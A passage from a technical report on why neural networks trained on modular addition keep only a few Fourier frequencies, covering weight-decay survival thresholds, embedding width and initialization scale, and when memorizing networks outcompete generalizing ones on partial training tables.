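dr/dt = s r^(ν−1) − λr,

where s is again the push from the loss gradient and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Whether the frequency grows depends on the degree ν:

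- **At degree 2**, both terms are proportional to r. The frequency grows whenever s is greater than λ, however weak it is.
- **At degree 3**, it grows only if r is greater than λ/s. A weaker frequency shrinks towards zero.
- **At degree 4**, r has to exceed the square root of λ/s. If λ/s is 0.01, the threshold is 0.1, compared with 0.01 at degree 3.

In the embedding model above, a neuron's weights for a frequency can keep growing only if s·e is greater than λ, so the embedding e must exceed λ/s. This threshold is the same for every neuron.

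The threshold also rises during training. Once a few frequencies have reduced the loss, the gradient shrinks and λ/s increases, so a frequency that was still growing can fall below the threshold and decay. This would explain why a network with room for every frequency keeps only a handful.

Missing frequencies can return more easily at degree 2 than at degree 3, as the earlier comparison of margin and norm suggested. At degree 2, training settles where the push towards each active frequency equals λ. In the model with clean cosines, whenever some frequencies are missing, the push towards at least one of them exceeds λ. At degree 3, the active frequencies settle where the product of strength and push, s·r, equals λ. A missing frequency with ten times their push therefore needs more than a tenth of their strength to grow (original derivations).

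Wang and colleagues independently describe weight decay as a survival threshold for neurons. They studied one-hot networks with one hidden layer and small starting weights, using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Early in training, each frequency in a neuron evolves separately. If û, v̂ and ŵ are its strengths in the neuron's three lists of weights and the phases are aligned, then

dû/dt ≈ C v̂ŵ − λû,

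and v̂ and ŵ follow the same pattern. The constant C depends on the activation and the data.

Without weight decay, the equations would make each frequency grow without limit in a finite time. Wang and colleagues show that a frequency can still grow large with weight decay if this time, measured with C set to one, is less than C/λ. Among the frequencies that can, the fastest becomes the neuron's dominant frequency. When the three strengths all equal r, the time is 1/r, so the condition becomes r > λ/C, the degree-3 threshold above (original derivation).

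This threshold appears in a one-hot network because GELU's curvature near zero acts like a square when the weights are small. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero and keeps the same degree at every scale, so one-hot ReLU networks with one hidden layer should have no such threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested four strengths of weight decay, training on 80% of the pairs and giving 10% of the training examples random labels:

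| Weight decay λ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training examples, including the random labels, but gets 0% on held-out pairs |
| 0.0001 | Fits nearly all training examples and generalizes |
| 0.0005 | Generalizes and ignores the random labels |
| 0.001 | Does not converge |

Most neurons' norms shrank towards zero while a few grew, and the neurons whose norms grew had most of their Fourier power at one frequency.

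A threshold that acts on each neuron separately is not enough to explain why few frequencies survive. If 90% of 512 neurons died at random and the remaining 51 had each learned one of 56 frequencies independently, they would still cover about 34 frequencies (original calculation). In a network with an embedding, however, the threshold can remove a frequency from all neurons at once.

### Which frequencies survive in an embedding

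*Survival of the Fittest Representation* contains the most direct experiments on this selection. The researchers trained networks with an embedding of length 128 and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each on addition modulo 59. They trained on 80% of the pairs for 30,000 steps, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.5. Only three to five of the 29 available frequencies survived. If each of the 100 neurons in a layer had received a frequency independently at random, fewer than one frequency would have been missing on average (original calculation).

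Before training, the researchers measured each frequency's signal, its squared strength in the embedding. They then trained networks from ten starting embeddings, 50 times each, with new hidden-layer weights and a new selection of training pairs every time. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and how often it survived was 0.85.

The correlation is striking because, with 128 random coordinates, the initial signals typically differ from their average by only about 9% (original calculation). Small differences in the embedding can evidently determine which frequencies survive, as one would expect if strong frequencies attract all neurons at once.

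To test whether the signal causes survival, the researchers changed it before training. When they made one frequency much stronger than the rest, it survived almost every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. They also built embeddings with two strong frequencies and almost nothing at the others. The stronger of the two always survived, and the weaker one survived more often as they made it stronger.

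The initial signal doesn't fully determine which frequencies survive. Frequencies that the researchers had reduced almost to zero sometimes came back. In another test, they kept only the frequency that had become strongest in an earlier run and removed all the others from the starting embedding. The network restored some of them and ended with four. When they kept the two strongest, the network used only those two and reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷. When they kept one or two randomly chosen frequencies instead, it ended with at least three.

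These revivals are consistent with the threshold model. The researchers removed the frequencies only from the embedding, while the hidden layers kept their large random weights. In the model, the embedding's growth depends on the sum of hw, so it can grow from zero as long as the later weights are not zero. A frequency is permanently lost only if it is missing from all of them.

The researchers also looked at how each frequency's signal changed during the first few steps. Frequencies whose signal shrank less survived more often. A linear classifier that used both the signal and its early change predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. When three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that every frequency dies would be 83% to 90% accurate (original calculation). Therefore, unless the researchers balanced the two classes for this test, the classifier adds little to the evidence from their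 interventions.

Training seems to determine early which frequencies survive. The loss gradient for the embedding peaked around step 100 and was negligible after step 1,000, when weight decay became the main influence. With these settings, a frequency that receives no gradient shrinks to less than 1% of its strength in 1,000 steps (original calculation). The researchers could describe the signals over this period with linear equations. In these equations, some pairs of frequencies helped each other grow and others competed.

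Stronger weight decay left fewer frequencies, as the threshold λ/s predicts. Without weight decay, all 29 survived, but the network didn't generalize. That count is weak evidence of what the network computed, because the random starting embedding contains every frequency and nothing removed them.

The threshold formula is only a rough guide to these experiments because it assumes gradient flow with an L2 penalty, not AdamW. The networks also had two hidden layers, so their degree was 4 rather than 3 if they had no biases.

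Freezing the embedding would be a useful test of the threshold model. Researchers who froze the embedding found that networks generalized much better when it was longer than 59, the modulus. A random embedding of at least that length contains a perfect circle for every frequency, which later layers can extract with a linear map. In a network with only one hidden ReLU layer, freezing the embedding would also lower the degree of the trainable weights from 3 to 2. The threshold model predicts that such a network would keep many more frequencies than one with a trainable embedding.

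### Longer embeddings and wider hidden layers

A network with an embedding can be made wider by lengthening the vector that represents each number or by adding hidden neurons. The published results suggest opposite effects of width, but they concern different kinds.

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* reports that more frequencies survived as the embedding grew from 16 to 128 dimensions, while the hidden layers stayed at 100 neurons. The researchers view the frequencies as competing for embedding dimensions. Each frequency needs two dimensions, so space could be a limit at 16 dimensions, where only eight frequencies fit, but not at 128, where all 29 fit easily.

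The starting weights offer another explanation. Each weight was drawn with a standard deviation of one, whatever the length of the embedding. Going from 16 to 128 dimensions made each frequency's starting strength about 2.8 times as large, which would lift more frequencies above a fixed threshold. It also made the starting signals more equal, with their typical variation falling from 25% to 9% (original calculations). Keeping the total starting strength constant would show whether the extra dimensions matter in themselves.

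McCracken and colleagues increased the number of hidden neurons and found that networks learned fewer frequencies. They write that they don't fully understand this effect, and that the number of frequencies still grows logarithmically with the modulus at every width.

One possible reason, based on the embedding model, is that more neurons make the leading frequencies grow faster in the embedding, so the loss falls sooner and the others have less time to pass the threshold. The counting method might also contribute, because a count that includes weak secondary frequencies within neurons could fall even if the main ones stayed the same. In a separate experiment modulo 59, McCracken and colleagues found that these secondary frequencies became rarer as width increased from 512 to about 16,000 neurons.

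The two findings are compatible because a longer embedding can preserve more frequencies while a wider hidden layer reduces their number. An experiment that varied both, with the same starting strength for each frequency, could measure the two effects separately.

A shortage of neurons doesn't explain the small counts either. The transformer modulo 113 had more than the 4(p−1) neurons that the full-coverage theorem assumes. The networks modulo 59 had 100 neurons per layer, fewer than the 232 the theorem assumes. But at six neurons per frequency, 100 would be enough for 16 frequencies, and only three to five survived.

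In one-hot networks, increasing the width should leave fewer frequencies missing, the opposite of what McCracken and colleagues found, because each additional neuron is another chance to cover a missing frequency. If each neuron chooses its frequency independently at p = 113, going from 100 to 250 neurons would reduce the average number of missing frequencies from about 9 to 0.6 (original calculation).

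Covering more frequencies also makes better use of a fixed number of equally strong neurons. He and colleagues compared networks of 128 such neurons, dividing them among different numbers of frequencies:

| Frequencies used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

All these networks have the same norm, so the comparison excludes putting that norm into fewer, stronger neurons. Above degree 2, concentrating the norm this way can give a small set of frequencies a lower weight decay penalty.

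### The scale of the starting weights

The experiments above also differ widely in the overall size of their starting weights. According to Kunin and colleagues, very large starting weights put a network in the kernel regime, where training changes its features little. With very small ones, a network tends to learn features one after another. The networks trained on addition modulo 59 started with weights of standard deviation 1, while Wang and colleagues used 1/√M for a network with M hidden neurons, which is 0.044 at 512 neurons.

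Without weight decay, a smaller initialization scale mainly delays learning. In the proof by He and colleagues, halving the starting height of every wave roughly doubles the time a neuron needs to settle on a frequency, but it settles on the same one. With weight decay, a smaller scale can make frequencies die out at degree 3. A frequency must start above λ/s to survive, so halving every starting strength has the same effect on survival as doubling λ. At degree 2, the scale doesn't affect which frequencies can grow.

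This complicates experiments on width, because common initialization methods use smaller weights in wider networks. An illustrative calculation for this report assumes a one-hot network of degree 3 with 512 neurons, where a given frequency has a 1% chance of starting above the threshold in each neuron. It would then start above the threshold in about five neurons on average. Making the network four times as wide and halving its starting weights would lower the chance per neuron to about 10⁻⁸, because large values become extremely rare in a Gaussian distribution. The frequency would then almost certainly die in all 2,048 neurons.

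The calculation assumes that the push s and the weight decay λ are constant, and that the strength of a single random wave determines whether its frequency survives. Real networks are less extreme, but the example shows why changing the width without controlling the starting scale can give misleading results. A better test would vary only the starting scale, keeping the width and weight decay fixed. If the threshold explains the missing frequencies, a larger scale should preserve more of them in networks with a trainable embedding but make little difference in one-hot ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

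## What changes when only part of the addition table is used for training

The theorem that a max-margin network uses every frequency assumes training on all p² pairs. Most grokking experiments train on only some of them. Nanda and colleagues, for example, trained their transformer on 30% of the table. Leaving out pairs changes the optimization problem, and if the training set is small enough, the all-frequency network no longer has the largest margin.

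### How missing pairs change the problem

The margin is the correct answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer across the training pairs. Pairs outside the training set don't constrain it, so the network can answer them wrongly without reducing the margin. At p = 113, the full table has 12,769 pairs and 1.43 million comparisons between a correct and a wrong answer. Training on 30% of the table leaves about 3,830 pairs and 429,000 comparisons.

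Removing constraints can raise the largest possible margin but never lower it. The all-frequency network keeps the margin it had, because it leads by the same amount on every pair. However, the proof that no other network does better relies on the symmetry of the complete table in two places:

1. On the complete table, the u(a)² term from the squared activation contributes nothing to the average lead. If some cells of a row are missing, this term can favour the answers that remain, and a neuron can gain margin from it.
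2. Averaging over all pairs leaves only products of the same frequency in a neuron's three lists of weights. On an incomplete table, products of different frequencies can also contribute, so the best neuron may no longer have a single frequency.

For some incomplete tables, a different weighting of the training pairs might still certify the all-frequency network as optimal. The proof by Morwani and colleagues uses equal weights on all p² pairs, so it doesn't establish whether such a weighting exists.

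The logits of a network with clean cosines depend only on how far a candidate is from the correct answer, so its margin is the same on any training set (original observation). Leaving pairs out of training therefore doesn't change how these networks' margins compare, and gives no new advantage to those with fewer frequencies. But other kinds of networks may now match or exceed their margins.

### A network that memorizes its training pairs

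Morwani and colleagues describe one competitor in an appendix to show that a network can fit the table without learning waves. This network has two neurons for each pair (a, b), both with a weight of 1 for the first number a. The first neuron also has a weight of 1 for the second number b and an output weight of 1/4 for the answer a + b. For the second neuron, these two weights are −1 and −1/4. All other weights are zero.

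- If both input numbers match, the first neuron adds (1 + 1)²/4 = 1 to the correct logit and the second adds nothing.
- If only one number matches, the neurons add 1/4 and −1/4, which cancel.
- If neither number matches, both neurons are inactive.

The correct answer's logit is therefore 1 higher than any other on every training pair, but all logits are zero on the remaining pairs, so the network has learned nothing about them.

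The following calculation of this network's margin under the L2,3 norm is original:

1. As with the best single neuron in the theorem, the most efficient choice is to give a neuron's three nonzero weights the same magnitude x. Each neuron then has norm √3·x, and the correct logit is (2x)²·x = 4x³.
2. For n training pairs, the network has 2n neurons, and the cube of its L2,3 norm is 2n × 3√3·x³. Setting this to 1 gives x³ = 1/(6√3·n).
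3. The normalized margin is 4x³ = 2/(3√3·n), or about 0.385/n.

The all-frequency network has a margin of √(2/27)/(√p (p−1)), regardless of the number of training pairs, n. The memorizing network has a larger margin when n is below √2(p−1)√p. This threshold is about 834 pairs at p = 71, or 17% of the addition table, and 1,684 pairs at p = 113, or 13%. The accompanying table shows the memorizing network's margin as a multiple of the all-frequency network's (original calculations).

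| Share of pairs used in training | p = 23 | p = 71 | p = 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.64 | 3.31 | 2.64 |
| 10% | 2.82 | 1.65 | 1.32 |
| 20% | 1.41 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The true crossover could be higher, because better memorizing networks exist. For example, giving each neuron small output weights of the opposite sign for all the other answers raises the margin by 0.7% at p = 71, which moves the threshold from 834 to 840 pairs. More elaborate networks might raise the margin much more. Combining the memorizing network with the all-frequency one doesn't help, because the combination's margin lies between the margins of the two networks.

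Memorizing also takes many neurons. The construction has about 1,670 at the crossover for p = 71, compared with 4(p−1) = 280 in the theorem, although half of them are unnecessary. Without the second neuron for each training pair, a wrong answer's logit can reach at most 2x³, while the correct answer's is still 4x³. The remaining neurons can be larger for the same total norm, so the guaranteed margin is again 2/(3√3·n). The 500 neurons that Morwani and colleagues used could then memorize 500 pairs, or 10% of the table at p = 71. This smaller construction also answers an unseen pair wrongly whenever the pair has the same number in the same position as a training pair, because it then raises only wrong logits.

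Ordinary weight decay makes memorizing less competitive in networks with squared activation, because the L2 norm penalizes dividing strength among many neurons. Memorizing with one neuron per pair gives a larger normalized margin than a network with seven well-chosen frequencies and six neurons for each only when there are fewer than about 374 training pairs at p = 71 (7% of the table) or 667 at p = 113 (5%). These original estimates use the same sets of seven frequencies as the earlier L2 comparisons.

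The threshold is also a much smaller share of the table for sums of more than two numbers. For k numbers, the same construction with 2^(k−1) neurons per training example gives a threshold of (p−1)(2p)^((k−1)/2) examples. For four numbers modulo 47, this is about 42,000 out of 4.9 million, or 0.9% (original calculation). Li and colleagues trained on half the inputs for this task, far above the threshold, and their network used every frequency.

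### The crossover in transformers

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) measured a similar crossover in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, using one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113 with AdamW. They call a solution efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm, which is close to having a large normalized margin. They measured memorization alone by training transformers on random labels, and generalization alone by training on large parts of the real table and keeping only networks in which waves accounted for more than 95% of the logits' norm.

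To produce a given logit, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm as the training set grew, while the generalizing networks needed about the same norm at every size. Varma and colleagues conclude that the two solutions are equally efficient at a critical training set size, which they estimate at somewhat below 1,500 pairs, or 12% of the table. This is close to the 13% calculated for the squared-activation network, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the architectures and norms differ.

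They tested the idea by training transformers on the full table until the models generalized, then continuing on a small subset. When the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the other pairs fell sharply to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The critical size was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as expected if the relative efficiency of the two solutions decides the outcome, since weight decay affects both.

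Near the critical size, some transformers ended with a mixture of the two solutions. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six settled at intermediate accuracy on unseen pairs. Others stayed there for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

Stopping training too early can therefore make the critical size look larger than it is. Singh and colleagues estimated the critical size at about 25% of the table because their transformers did not generalize from that share or less without help from a trained teacher. At 20%, or about 2,290 pairs modulo 107, they trained for 30,000 iterations. Varma and colleagues saw generalization from fewer pairs, but after far longer training. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different loss functions. Still, a network that memorizes at 20% may not have trained for long enough.

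### How many pairs are enough to generalize

Theorems about learning from partial data ask whether a network will answer unseen pairs correctly, which doesn't determine how many frequencies it uses.

Mohamadi and colleagues study the same one-hot, squared-activation network as the full-table theorem, but measure its size by the L∞ norm because that norm is connected to Adam and AdamW. Their theorem covers widths between 8p and a fixed multiple of p. If the network's normalized margin on n random training pairs is at least proportional to p, its error rate on the whole table is at most about √(p^(5/3)/n), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The number of pairs needed to guarantee a given error rate therefore grows roughly as p^(5/3). Since the table has p² pairs, the share needed shrinks as p grows.

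The proof adds random noise to every weight. When the margin is large, the noise changes the logits too little to change the predictions. The weights then don't need to be very precise, which limits how closely they can be tailored to the training pairs. Mohamadi and colleagues use waves to construct a network with a large enough margin. In their experiments, networks trained on 2p^(5/3) pairs with a tiny L∞ penalty generalized.

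A network can meet the margin condition without using every frequency. At p = 113, if all neurons have equally large weights and produce clean cosines, the 14 frequencies with a logit gap of 10.38 reach 73% of the full set's L∞ margin, and the transformer's five key frequencies reach 48% (original calculations). The theorem requires only a margin proportional to p, so it applies equally to all three sets.

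Mohamadi and colleagues contrast this with kernel methods, which choose their features before seeing the data and learn only how to combine them. A network behaves approximately like a kernel method early in training, while its features have barely changed. Because one-hot inputs don't encode the order of the numbers, learning the addition table is as hard for a kernel method as learning every relabelled version of it at once. The theorem shows that such a method needs a constant share of all p² pairs to achieve a low squared error. It is still unknown whether it also needs that many to choose the right answer.

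Changing the activation can reduce the requirement further. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) replaces ReLU with a sine and applies the same input weights to every number. Two sine neurons are then enough to add any fixed quantity of numbers. For networks of constant width, any solution that fits roughly p training examples generalizes. This bound depends on the number of weights, not on a norm or margin. It is nearly optimal for training methods that treat the answers as interchangeable labels.

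For wide sine networks, Huang and Li prove a bound based on the margin instead. They divide the margin by the largest sum of absolute output weights leading to any one answer. If this ratio is at least some fixed constant, the error rate is at most about p/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The bound is informative only when n is well above p², but a table for two numbers has only p² pairs. It is more useful for longer sums, which have far more possible inputs.

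Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove, without assuming a large margin, that ReLU networks can generalize from part of the table. Their theorems follow training from specially constructed starting weights. The first theorem uses the pairs for which b − a is a nonzero square modulo p, which make up just under half of the table. The second includes each pair with a probability of 80%, a figure they chose to make the proof work. Neither share is a minimum. They don't show that training from ordinary random weights reaches the constructed starting region.

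The table summarizes the requirements, without constants and logarithmic factors in the first three rows.

| Source | Network with one hidden layer | Norm | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Square, width proportional to p | L∞ | p^(5/3) |
| Huang and Li | Sine, constant width | None | p |
| Huang and Li | Sine, width at least 2p | Largest sum of output weights for one answer | More than p² |
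| Kumar and Sankaranarayanan | ReLU, width at least p(p² + 3)/2 | None | Just under half of the table, chosen by a rule |
| Kumar and Sankaranarayanan | ReLU, width p²(p−1)² | None | A random 80% of the table, for large p |

At p = 101, the widths in the last two rows are about 515,000 and 102 million neurons (original calculations), far larger than those in experiments.

### Frequency counts at different training shares

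Nanda and colleagues trained transformers on between 30% and 90% of the addition table and found no clear trend in the number of frequencies. This is the most direct evidence on whether the training share affects that number.

For one-hot ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the evidence comes from comparing separate studies. Swaroop trained on 30% of the pairs, McCracken and colleagues on 90%, and Morwani and colleagues on 100%, and all three studies found all or nearly all frequencies. The studies also used different moduli and optimizers, so the comparison could miss a small effect of the training share, but a large one is unlikely. The counts in *Grokking Can Be Steered* can't show this effect because they all come from networks trained on 60% of the pairs.

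Kumar and Sankaranarayanan varied the training share between 50% and 80% in networks with three and four hidden layers, but they measured a different quantity, the Fourier fraction, which is the share of the variation in the hidden neurons' activity that depends only on the sum a + b. It adds up the contributions of all frequencies, so it can't distinguish a network with five frequencies from one with 56. They also adjusted the last layer's learning rate for each training share, so even the trend in the Fourier fraction would not isolate the effect of the training share.

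The smallest training share in these counts is 30%, well above the calculated crossover at p = 71 or p = 113. Below the crossover, the max-margin network may not consist of waves. A memorizing neuron's input weights for each number form a single spike, which contains every frequency equally. Assigning such neurons to their strongest frequency could make a network that has only memorized its training pairs appear to cover every frequency.
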